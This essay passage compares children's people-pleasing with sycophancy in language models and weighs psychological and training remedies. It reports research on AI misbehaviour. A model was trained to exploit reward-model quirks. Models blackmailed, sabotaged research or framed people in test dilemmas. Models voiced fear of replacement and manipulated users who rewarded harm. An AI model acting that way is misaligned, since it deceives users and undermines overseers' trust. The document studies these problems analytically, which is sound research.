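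In *Appeasement*, Bailey, Dugard and colleagues (2023) propose that hostages who seem fond of a captor may be calming him to stay alive. People sometimes call this apparent fondness Stockholm syndrome, but they point out that little research supports that diagnosis. Jaycee Dugard was herself kidnapped and held captive for 18 years.

Another co-author, the neuroscientist Stephen Porges, told NICABM, an organization that trains clinicians, that appeasement is partly duplicitous, because the captive signals being on the captor's side without having surrendered. He was interviewing three abduction survivors, all of whom resented the idea of Stockholm syndrome. In the Elizabeth Smart Foundation's *Fight, Flight, Freeze, or Appease*, Smart, who also survived an abduction, recalls how often people applied that label to her after her rescue.

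If these survivors are right, a person can act warmly towards someone for years without wanting their approval. But a few accounts can't show how common this is. Survivors also have good reason to resent the suggestion that they loved a captor, whether or not they felt attached at the time.

Bailey and colleagues base their explanation on polyvagal theory, Porges's account of how the vagus nerve, which runs from the brainstem to the heart and other organs, governs social and defensive behaviour. In *Why The Polyvagal Theory Is Untenable* (2026), nearly 40 specialists conclude that the theory's main premises conflict with what physiologists and evolutionary biologists know. The paper's first author chose which specialists to invite, and the Mindsight Institute's *Polyvagal Theory, Scientific Dialogue, and the Integrative Path of Interpersonal Neurobiology* lists a published reply by Porges.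 The specialists' critique is mostly about nerves, so survivors could be right about why they appeased a captor even if the theory is wrong about the physiology.

In *Understanding Resistance Among Survivors of Domestic Violence and Abuse*, a British interview study, women who had lived with violent partners describe several kinds of compliance. One kept quiet while she planned how to leave, because she knew silence reduced her partner's anger. Another always ended up wearing a top she hated because her partner had said he liked it. Some gave up their hobbies deliberately to avoid conflict, and others did so without noticing, because keeping their partners happy took all their attention. The woman who was planning to leave could have kept quiet without caring what her partner thought of her, but from outside she may have looked as eager to please as the others.

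Controlled evidence is scarce, since no experimenter could ethically frighten people as a captor does. Therapy in Nutshell's *The Fawn Response to Sexual Harassment or Assault* describes a milder case, a 2001 study of how young women respond to sexist questions in a job interview. Women who only imagined the interview mostly expected to be angry and to object. Those who went through it were more often afraid, and none refused to answer. They also wanted the job, so fear may not fully explain why they answered. The study does show that people can be wrong about how they would react to a threat, which is a reason to be cautious about questionnaires.

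### What the questionnaires measure

The best-tested questionnaire in this area, the *Identification With the Aggressor Scale*, measures how victims adapt to an abuser, including how hypersensitive they become to the abuser and how far they replace their own will with the abuser's. *Knowing the Abuser Inside and Out* (2021) describes the scale's development with 318 students and then a second group of 368. Scores were higher among students who reported childhood abuse, and higher when the abuse was more severe, repeated or committed by a parental figure.

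These correlations come from online surveys of student volunteers, whose memory and outlook could bias their answers, as in the family surveys. The scale also can't settle the third claim, because a victim might learn an abuser's wishes and satisfy them to be safe, to be loved or both.

Questionnaires about people-pleasing in general have been weaker. *The Mental Health Implications of People‐Pleasing* (2025), which presents a Chinese questionnaire, reviews a popular 24-item quiz by Harriet Braiker. A score of 16 or more supposedly indicates a severe syndrome, but no evidence supports the cut-offs or shows that the quiz is reliable or valid. The quiz also combines items about thoughts, habits and fearful feelings into one total, so two people could get the same score for different reasons. Another test includes the statement "If I sense that someone does not like me, it bothers me." This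 comes closer to measuring a wish for approval, though plenty of people who are bothered by being disliked still say what they think.

### Approval as an innate reward

Fear can't easily explain why most five-year-olds flatter a harmless stranger about a drawing. Steven Byrnes, who researches AI safety and the brain, has suggested another motive. In *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa* (2025), he says the brain has a built-in reward function that makes pain bad, food good when one is hungry, and dozens of other things good or bad. He argues that some of these innate rewards are social and depend on small groups of cells in the hypothalamus.

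In *Social drives 1*, Byrnes divides the effects of this proposed circuit into four kinds of reward. One, which he calls Approval Reward, comes from the thought that someone you like or admire thinks well of you. The thought alone can trigger it, even when nobody is watching. The girl could practise in an empty house and enjoy imagining her father's face when he hears the piece. The operant account predicts that her practice will fade without his smiles, but on Byrnes's account she can supply a version of the reward herself.

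If he is right, the third claim is true of nearly everyone, and the first claim becomes less important. Children would want approval before any parent attached conditions to it, and conditional regard would mainly teach them how to get it. Some children might also be born with a stronger drive and become people-pleasers in an ordinary family.

His account also separates ordinary pleasing from fawning. He thinks the brain treats other people as friends or enemies to varying degrees, and that approval is rewarding when it comes from a friend. A girl who saw her father as an enemy would get little pleasure from his praise, so if she still flattered him, fear would be a better explanation.

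The cell groups are hypothetical, and Byrnes designed the theory partly to explain everyday experience, so that experience is only a weak test of it. Asaba and Gweon's experiments provide better evidence that children want people to think well of them, because the preschoolers' choice of toy depended on what the adult had already seen, as it would for someone with a goal. But wanting to look competent for five minutes is very different from basing one's self-worth on approval, and none of these children had to give up anything they cared about.

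### Whether reward becomes a goal

Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, argued in his 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target* that training an agent with a reward does not by itself show that the agent wants the reward. By this reasoning, we can't conclude that a model wants approval just because preference training rewards it for approval. Turner calls an agent a reward optimizer if it reliably chooses reward without completing the task over completing the task without reward. If the task is eating pizza, for example, a reward optimizer would give up the pizza to get the reward. A language model would fit this definition if it reliably chose a useless reply with a high rating over a useful reply with a low one.

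Turner argues that during training, reward strengthens whatever computations led to it, and that those computations need not be about reward. The reward model scores a response only after the language model has finished writing it, and the language model normally never receives the score as text.

If praise for business plans earns high scores, training might strengthen a simple rule, such as responding warmly when someone presents a plan. It might also strengthen a more elaborate process that works out what the rater wants to hear and then writes it. If every rater likes praise, both earn the same score, so the scores don't favour the elaborate process. If raters differ, a model that can tell them apart will score higher. Williams and colleagues' model learned to do this with simulated users, and encouraged harmful behaviour only in the few who rewarded it. A model with a goal of approval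 would need to predict what pleases someone, but a model could also make such predictions and use them only as cues for which habit to follow.

In a note added in 2023, Turner limited the argument to model-free policy-gradient methods, which adjust behaviour directly from rewards without planning ahead. These include PPO, which developers have often used for RLHF. Critics object that the finished model may still be able to plan. Language models can reason in writing, and their training data describes how developers train them, so a model might work out what earns reward and aim for it. If aiming for reward scored better than simple habits, training would reinforce it. Turner's argument is therefore a good reason not to assume that a model wants approval, but it can't rule out that some model does.

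The argument doesn't apply to the girl, because people do plan by imagining consequences, at least for important decisions. She remembers how her father looked the last time she complained, and he will be there to react again tomorrow, so she can anticipate his disappointment if she quits. She may also fear losing his affection in particular, which another adult's approval couldn't replace.

By the time a user talks to a finished model, the ratings that shaped it have already been given, and its replies can't change them. The model can still respond to signs of approval or disapproval in the conversation, such as "thanks" or "that's wrong", but this doesn't require a fear of losing the user. A thumbs-up can affect the model only if the developer uses the rating in later training.

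A lasting goal is still possible. A woman may keep trying to please her father after he has died, and a model might likewise keep pursuing a goal it acquired in training when no reward follows. Showing that a model does this would require evidence from the trained model, either its reports about itself or its internal activity.

### What models say about their upbringing

*When AI Takes the Couch* (2025) treated ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini as psychotherapy clients. The models were asked open questions about their early years, relationships and fears, and then given standard questionnaires on psychiatric symptoms and personality. The published data cover 525 sessions.

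Grok and especially Gemini told consistent stories in which training was a painful childhood. In these stories, pretraining was a chaotic time of taking in the whole internet, reinforcement learning was like having strict parents, and tests in which people try to provoke bad behaviour were a form of abuse. The models also described a lasting fear of making mistakes and being replaced. Claude refused to play the client. The researchers argued that the stories went beyond role-play, partly because they stayed consistent across many questions.

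A model could produce these stories without having feared anything. Its pretraining text includes memoirs, accounts of therapy, technical descriptions of RLHF and fiction about machines that dread replacement. A therapist who asks about early years assumes the client had a childhood, and a model that has to answer as the client can invent one by matching the stages of training to the stages of a life. Training rewards some responses and discourages others, so "strict parents" is an obvious match. The stories' consistency adds little evidence of fear, since a model that continues text well should also keep a character's story consistent.

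Sycophancy may also contribute, as Barris warned about models' confessions, because a model that tends to accept a user's framing will accept a therapist's. The therapist has then supplied part of the theory, as with Walker's clients.

The questionnaire results support the same conclusion. When the researchers asked one question at a time, as in therapy, the models could score high enough to suggest several disorders in a person. When they presented a whole questionnaire at once, ChatGPT and Grok often recognized it and gave answers with few symptoms. This resembles impression management, since people also hide symptoms on tests they recognize. It is equally possible that the models reproduced the healthy answers that usually accompany a familiar test in text. Either way, the scores depend too much on the format to measure fear reliably.

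A stricter version of the study would ask the model about a stage of training that never took place. If the model described its pain at that stage just as vividly, its stories would not depend on anything that had happened to it. The researchers could also vary the therapist's expectations. If the model reported a miserable upbringing to a gloomy therapist and a happy one to a cheerful therapist, it would be fitting its account to the listener.

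### Warmth and fear inside a model

In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (2026), Anthropic's researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write short stories about characters who felt particular emotions, and recorded the model's internal activity for each of 171 emotion words. This gave them a characteristic pattern of activity for each word, such as "afraid" or "loving". They could then strengthen or weaken a pattern while the model was answering a user and see how its behaviour changed.

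The model became more sycophantic when the researchers strengthened its internal patterns for "happy", "loving" and "calm", and harsher when they weakened them. This is causal evidence, unlike the models' stories about childhood, because the researchers changed the patterns themselves.

The patterns that increased sycophancy resemble warmth and contentment. This counts against the idea that the model flattered people because something in it worked like a fawning child's fear. If that were the cause, making the model calmer should have reduced the flattery, as it would in a child who no longer felt threatened. The result also counts against Jester's comparison of models with anxiously attached clients. It is consistent with the sycophancy directions in open models, which may partly reflect a cheerful tone.

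But a model could be warm towards a user without wanting the user's approval. In ordinary writing, affectionate people often praise and seldom contradict. A model that learned this association would agree more whenever its writing became more loving, even if it represented nothing about what the user thought of it. The researchers also found that the same patterns respond to the emotions of users and fictional characters, so the patterns represent the emotion relevant to the current text rather than a lasting mood of the model's own. The researchers do not claim that the model feels anything.

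Artificially strengthening a pattern shows that it can cause sycophancy, but not that it usually does. To test the third claim more directly, researchers would have to find a pattern that represents the model's expectation that this user will approve, and weaken it without changing the warmth of the writing. If the flattery then stopped, that expectation would be part of its cause.

### Telling a habit from a goal

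Fear, habit and a goal of approval can all produce the same "yes" while circumstances stay the same. They lead to different behaviour when the evaluator changes:

| Change in the evaluator | Habit of agreeing | Appeasement out of fear | Goal of approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Becomes gentle and harmless | Agrees as before | Agrees less | Agrees as before |
| Starts to admire people who argue | Agrees as before | Argues only if it feels safe | Argues, even against sound views |
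| Starts to approve of something unrelated, such as short words | Ignores it | Ignores it unless long words bring anger | Uses short words |

The last row is the most informative because short words have nothing to do with agreement. Similarly, if the girl's father began to admire people who get up early, she might set an alarm if she wanted his good opinion, but she wouldn't if she only had a habit of saying "yes."

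In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Anthropic researchers and their collaborators gave a model documents describing invented quirks of reward models, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate, and trained it to exploit many of them. The model also exploited quirks it had only read about. Training had never rewarded those responses, so a collection of separate habits is a poor explanation for them. A model can therefore acquire something close to a goal of scoring well with its evaluators. Since the researchers set out to create that goal, the experiment can't show whether ordinary preference training does so.

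The same test is harder to interpret if a researcher tells an ordinary chatbot what a user likes. Developers train chatbots to follow instructions and adapt to preferences, so a chatbot that switched to short words might be treating the preference as a request. The switch would be better evidence of a goal if the chatbot broke a rule it normally follows in order to avoid long words, for example by leaving out a necessary warning from medical advice because it contained them.

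If a model wanted approval, it would flatter, back down or take the user's side depending on which worked best, so a model unusually prone to one of these should often be prone to the others. Ye and colleagues give the example of Gemini, which was the most sycophantic model on one benchmark and the least on another. This fits separate habits better than a single goal of approval. But one model on two benchmarks is weak evidence, and a model that wanted approval might still score differently if it recognized what users wanted more reliably in one kind of conversation than in the other.

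## Interventions that reduce people-pleasing and sycophancy

If children and language models seek approval for the same reason, a treatment that works on one should have a counterpart that works on the other. For children, the psychological theories point to unconditional regard, which is affection that stays the same whatever the child does. This doesn't mean praising everything, since a father can tell his daughter that her left hand was uneven at the piano and be as affectionate at dinner as usual.

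### Writing about being accepted

Brummelman, Thomaes and colleagues (2014), in *Unconditional Regard Buffers Children's Negative Self-Feelings*, tested a brief version of this treatment on 247 Dutch pupils aged 11 to 15. Each pupil spent 15 minutes writing about a time they had made a mistake or done something stupid. One group wrote about a peer who still valued them afterwards, another about a peer who then valued them less, and a control group about a peer who didn't really know them. Three weeks later, on the evening after they received their first report cards of the year, the pupils rated how ashamed, insecure and powerless they felt on a scale from 1 to 4.

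Low grades hurt less among pupils who had written about keeping a peer's regard. In this group, negative feelings were 0.10 points higher for a pupil who ranked about fifth from the bottom in a class of thirty than for an average pupil, a gap the researchers couldn't distinguish from zero. The gap was about 0.31 points in the control group and 0.33 among pupils who had written about losing a peer's regard.

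This gap measures contingent self-worth almost directly. The exercise shrank the gap without making the group happier overall, as the theory predicts. It had no detectable effect on the pupils' later grades, so they don't seem to have stopped trying.

The pupils who wrote about conditional regard felt no worse after low grades than the control group did. This is a problem for the first claim, because we might expect a reminder that regard depends on behaviour to make a bad grade hurt more. Perhaps pupils of this age already assume that their peers' regard is conditional, so they learned nothing new from the reminder.

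The main effect could also be much smaller than the estimate. The 95% interval for the difference from the control group runs from 0.02 to 0.39 points, and the pupils reported their feelings only once. The registry entry, ISRCTN's *Can briefly reflecting upon unconditional regard buffer adolescents negative self-feelings*, doesn't mark the study as registered in advance, so we can't be sure the researchers chose this analysis before they saw the data.

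In *How does Conditional Regard Impact Well-being and Eagerness to Learn?*, Wouters, Thomaes and colleagues (2018) had 131 first-year university students succeed or fail at something, then gave them regard that either did or didn't depend on the result. Conditional regard made failure more painful and success more pleasant. Success didn't improve the mood of students who received unconditional regard. A child might therefore have some reason to prefer a parent whose affection depends on her success, at least when she succeeds.

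Neither experiment measured people-pleasing, and a boy who is less ashamed of a bad mark may still laugh at jokes he doesn't find funny. CORDIS, the European Commission's database of research projects, describes a later project with a procedure that gives children a sense of unconditional regard. Researchers could use this procedure just before asking children to rate a drawing in front of the artist. If these children flattered the artist less than other children did, the procedure would have changed the behaviour that the first claim is about.

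### Teaching parents a different way to respond

A 15-minute writing exercise can't replace years of affection, so other researchers have tried to change how parents treat their children. The How-to Parenting Program, based on the book *How to Talk so Kids Will Listen & Listen so Kids Will Talk*, teaches 30 skills in seven weekly sessions. Parents learn to acknowledge a child's feelings, give reasons for rules, offer choices and describe a problem without attacking the child's character. They also practise descriptive praise, such as "I see toys on their shelf". The girl's father might say, "You got through the middle part without stopping," which describes what she did without judging her.

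In *How-to parenting program*, Mageau, Joussemet and colleagues (2022) randomly assigned 293 parents in Montreal to take the program immediately or 14 months later. Parents who took it reported giving more autonomy support than those on the waitlist, and the difference lasted a year, but their children reported only limited differences. This matters because the child's perception is what makes regard conditional. The trial may have missed a modest change in the children's reports, since only children aged eight or older filled in questionnaires, and about 110 of them rated their parents at the start. In a trial of another parenting intervention, children described their parents as less controlling, though the effects were modest.

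Joussemet, Mageau and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Impact of the How‐to Parenting Program on Child Mental Health*, followed the same families to see whether the children benefited. Parents rated two kinds of problem:

- **Externalizing problems**, such as opposition, aggression and rule-breaking, fell further in the program group. The difference was small, at about a fifth of a standard deviation. It was still significant after six months but not after a year.
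- **Internalizing problems**, such as anxiety, depression and withdrawal, fell by about the same amount in both groups.

Some parents read the book while on the waitlist. When the researchers excluded the 20 who said they had, the effect on externalizing problems rose to a third of a standard deviation. That figure is less trustworthy, because parents who choose to read a parenting book may differ from those who don't, and excluding them undoes some of the benefit of random assignment.

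The null result for internalizing problems is probably more relevant to people-pleasing, since a child who is anxious about approval would tend to score high on them. The fall in externalizing problems is harder to interpret, because it might mean that children felt more secure or that they had become more obedient. A people-pleasing child seldom argues or breaks rules, so a treatment that worked might make her more oppositional. For example, if a girl finally told her father that she hated practicing scales, he could truthfully report that she had begun to argue.

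The parents who did the rating were also the people a people-pleasing child would most want to satisfy, and half of them had just given up seven evenings for the program. TrialX's *Improving preschoolers mental health* describes a planned trial that would deal with part of this problem by comparing the program with another course of similar length and cost, among 320 parents of three- and four-year-olds, so that both groups would have made an effort. But even a clear success wouldn't show that unconditional regard alone was responsible, since the program also teaches warmth, consistent rules and explanation.

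### Changing what a model learns from

Developers can change a model's training far more precisely than anyone can change a child's upbringing. Yang and colleagues list three existing approaches to sycophancy: supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on artificial examples, fine-tuning only the parts of the model that produce the behaviour, and reinforcement learning on reasoning that takes account of uncertainty. All three retrain a model that is already sycophantic. Since their models were about as sycophantic after SFT as at the end of training, they recommend starting earlier, with the choice of pretraining text and SFT examples. This advice is sensible, but they inferred it from when sycophancy appeared and did not test it by retraining a model on cleaner data.

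Developers can also change the reward. Swapping the labels on OLMo 3's preference pairs almost stopped the model from giving in, but hardly any developer would want this, because it rewards the model for writing like a much weaker one. Ratings given after the outcome are more practical, though they improved shopping advice much more than they reduced sycophancy in general. The agreement penalty is still untested, and removing the internal signal for agreement from reward models gave mixed results.

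Results like these make it hard to say how much progress developers have made. The finished models that Yang and colleagues tested in 2026 scored far higher for siding with users' opinions than Claude did in Anthropic's analysis of personal guidance. The two results can't be ranked against each other, because Yang and colleagues tested small open models and forced a choice between two positions, while Anthropic assessed its own product in ordinary use.

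### Teaching a model the reasons

Anthropic has tried a method that looks more like the parenting program. In January 2026 it published a new constitution for Claude, a long description of the values and character it wants the model to have. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., 2026) reports experiments on training models with this document and with explanations of why some actions are better than others.

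Their main tests don't measure flattery. They put a model in a fictional dilemma where it could reach its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing a person for a crime. The table gives the average rate of such misconduct for Claude Sonnet 4 after different kinds of extra training:

| Extra training | Misconduct |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Examples of a model declining to misbehave in similar dilemmas | 15% |
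| The same kind of examples, with more reasoning about ethics | about 3% |
| Advice to users facing dilemmas of their own, revised to fit the constitution | about 1% |
| The same advice without the final revision | 19% |

In the second and third rows, the model in the examples always behaves well, so the difference between the two results comes largely from the reasoning. The researchers also tried choosing examples by their scores from the preference model used in RLHF, which worked even less well than the plain examples. They think those scores were a poor measure of conduct in these situations. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, a shorter account for the public, concludes that combining principles and demonstrations appears to work best.

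Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on ordinary-looking documents about the constitution and on stories about AIs that behave well. In one experiment, this cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. In about 12,000 of the stories, characters showed what the researchers call good "mental health" by setting boundaries, handling self-criticism and staying calm in difficult conversations. Adding these stories to the other documents reduced misconduct by a further factor of 1.3 to 3.

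Giving reasons is the closest match between a remedy for children and one for models. The parenting program teaches parents to give them, and Anthropic's training data includes them. According to self-determination theory, conditional regard leaves reasons out.

Such training could plausibly reduce sycophancy too. In the advice data, a user is tempted to break a rule to reach a reasonable goal, and a sycophantic model would tell them to go ahead. But blackmail and flattery may have different causes. Kutasov and colleagues attribute the blackmail mainly to gaps in safety training, which left the model to continue a dramatic story as its pretraining text would. That explanation fits flattery less well, because a model can praise a user's business plan in an ordinary chat, the kind of conversation its training covered best.

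Training a model against one test of sycophancy may not make it less sycophantic in other situations. In the experiments, Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had trained on dilemmas much like the blackmail test, almost never blackmailed anyone, but it still misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in unfamiliar situations. Similarly, a model trained to stand firm after "Are you sure?" might still praise a plan that leaves out the rent.

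### A model that never gives in

A developer can also overcorrect. Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 80 right. Users object to 10 of the right answers, and they object to 15 of the wrong ones by giving the correct answer. Three models would finish with these scores:

| How the model responds to objections | Right answers given up | Final score |
|---|---|---|
| Always gives in | 10 | 85 |
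| Never gives in | 0 | 80 |
| Gives in only when the user is right | 0 | 95 |

A test that counts only abandoned right answers gives the stubborn model a perfect score, even though its users end up with fewer right answers than users of the model that always gives in. The rebuttal test that Yang and colleagues used can detect this because it separately counts cases where giving in corrects a wrong answer. But their main comparison includes only the harmful cases, where giving in replaces a right answer with a wrong one, so a lower score there may reflect either better judgment or stubbornness.

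The test that retells a quarrel from the other side has a similar flaw. It measures how often a model clears both parties of blame. A contrarian model that blamed whoever was telling the story would get a perfect score, even though its verdict would depend entirely on who was asking.

A child who does the opposite of what others want can be just as dependent on their reactions. A girl who gives up the piano because her father loves it is still choosing what to play by his reaction. Brummelman and colleagues' measure would not count this as independence, since the goal is for pupils with good and bad grades to feel the same about themselves, and a pupil who felt proud of failing would not meet it. A good test for models would likewise compare answers to the same question when the user hopes for "yes", hopes for "no" or gives no hint, and would treat smaller differences as better.

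### Whether a model can receive unconditional regard

The girl learns what to practise from her father's comments about her left hand, and knows from his affection that she is still loved. Under conditional regard, his affection rises and falls with how favourable the comments are, whereas under unconditional regard it stays the same even as the comments change from day to day. Some psychologists recommend combining realistic feedback with unconditional regard to raise self-esteem without encouraging narcissism.

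Preference training has only the reward. Suppose a developer tried to express unconditional regard by adding 3 to the reward of every response. In the earlier worked example, agreeing responses would now have a reward of 3.5 instead of 0.5, and corrections would have 3 instead of 0. With β at 2, both weights become e^6 times as large. Z grows by the same factor, and dividing by it leaves the model agreeing 64% of the time, exactly as before:

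p × e^(β(r + 3)) / (Z × e^(3β)) = p × e^(βr) / Z

Here p is the response's starting probability. The same thing happens with any constant, and in DPO too, because both methods depend only on differences between responses. A reward must vary to teach the model anything, which makes it conditional by definition.

A lack of unconditional regard can't explain why some models flatter and others don't, because no preference-trained model has received such regard through the reward. That includes models that preference training made less sycophantic. For example, the reward was just as conditional when swapped labels taught OLMo 3 to stand firm.

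The reward may be better compared to the father's comments than to his affection, but that would undermine the shared cause in another way. If the reward is only a comment, nobody is withdrawing affection from the model. Its position is more like that of a piano pupil whose teacher marks her wrong notes and whose love she doesn't particularly want.

A more promising reply is that developers can use text to describe a stable character and ratings to criticize particular responses. Anthropic writes in its constitution that it doesn't want Claude's sense of security to depend on approval, which is very close to what Rogers wanted for children. A description like this doesn't change when a rater dislikes a response, and Kutasov and colleagues found that the benefits of training on such documents lasted through later reinforcement learning.

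Affection and feedback affect a child differently. A child learning the piano needs her father's affection before he comments on her playing, and if that affection is constant, she doesn't have to fear losing it. A model trained on text about a secure character, by contrast, may simply learn to write as that character would. That may be all that matters to a user, but it would still be imitation, and it wouldn't show that the model had ever been insecure.

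Two findings suggest that a model's behaviour can differ from the description. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the dilemma had a name other than Claude, and trained models answered differently when asked what Claude believes than when asked "what do you think". A girl can also recite what a good daughter believes without believing it. In her case we would suspect introjection, but a simpler explanation for the model is that the two questions prompt different text.

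Strengthening Claude's internal patterns for "calm" and "loving" made it more sycophantic, so a secure character might flatter more. If training on stories about good mental health works mainly by making a model calmer, it could increase flattery while reducing blackmail. The stories also show characters setting boundaries, which should reduce flattery, so developers would need to measure sycophancy before and after the training.

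An essay arguing that models lack a secure base proposes putting the relationship itself into the training text. Soon after pretraining, the model would read stories in which its character breaks one of its own values. Someone explains what went wrong and why it mattered, then carries on with the relationship, showing the father's combination of criticism and steady affection. On 10 July 2026, the essayist sealed the plan for an experiment to test whether a model trained in this developmental order holds its values under pressure better than one that gets explanations without the order. The essay reports no results, so it isn't yet evidence for or against the idea.

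Even a positive result would leave the cause unclear, because the developmental version has both a special order and stories of forgiveness, and either might help. Researchers could train a third model on the same episodes and explanations, but with endings in which the other person breaks off contact. If that model flattered more than the one whose character was forgiven, the constancy of the relationship would matter in addition to the explanations.

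### What a shared remedy would prove

The remedies match unevenly:

| Remedy for a child | Nearest remedy for a model | How well they match |
|---|---|---|
| Affection that doesn't vary | A constant added to every reward | No match: the constant cancels out |
| A lasting sense of being accepted | Stories and documents about a secure character | Uncertain: the model may only imitate the character |
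| Reasons for rules | Training on principles and reasoned examples | Close, but tested on blackmail more than on flattery |
| Fewer flatterers to copy | Less flattery in pretraining text and SFT examples | Close, and both work by imitation |
| No counterpart | Swapped preference labels, or changes to internal activity | No match |

The last row is weak evidence against a shared cause, because the remedy might work on the girl if someone could go back to her childhood and reverse what her father smiled at.

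The matches are also weaker evidence for a shared cause than they appear. Paracetamol lowers a fever whether flu or malaria caused it. Similarly, explaining the reasons for a rule helps almost any learner that can use them, including a pupil whose mistakes in long division have nothing to do with pleasing anyone. If explanation reduced flattery in both children and models, we would learn that both can apply a principle to new cases, but that result would be just as likely if their flattery had different causes.

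A remedy that works on both children and models would be better evidence of a shared cause if it changed only that supposed cause. To test whether the cause is conditional approval, researchers would keep the reasons, examples and criticism the same and change only whether acceptance depends on behaviour. They could do this with children by using the procedure for inducing unconditional regard, and with models by changing only the endings of the stories. If both then flattered less, the result would support the conditional approval explanation, because imitation and ordinary reward don't easily predict it. If only the children changed, it would suggest that approval matters to a child in a way that it doesn't to a model.
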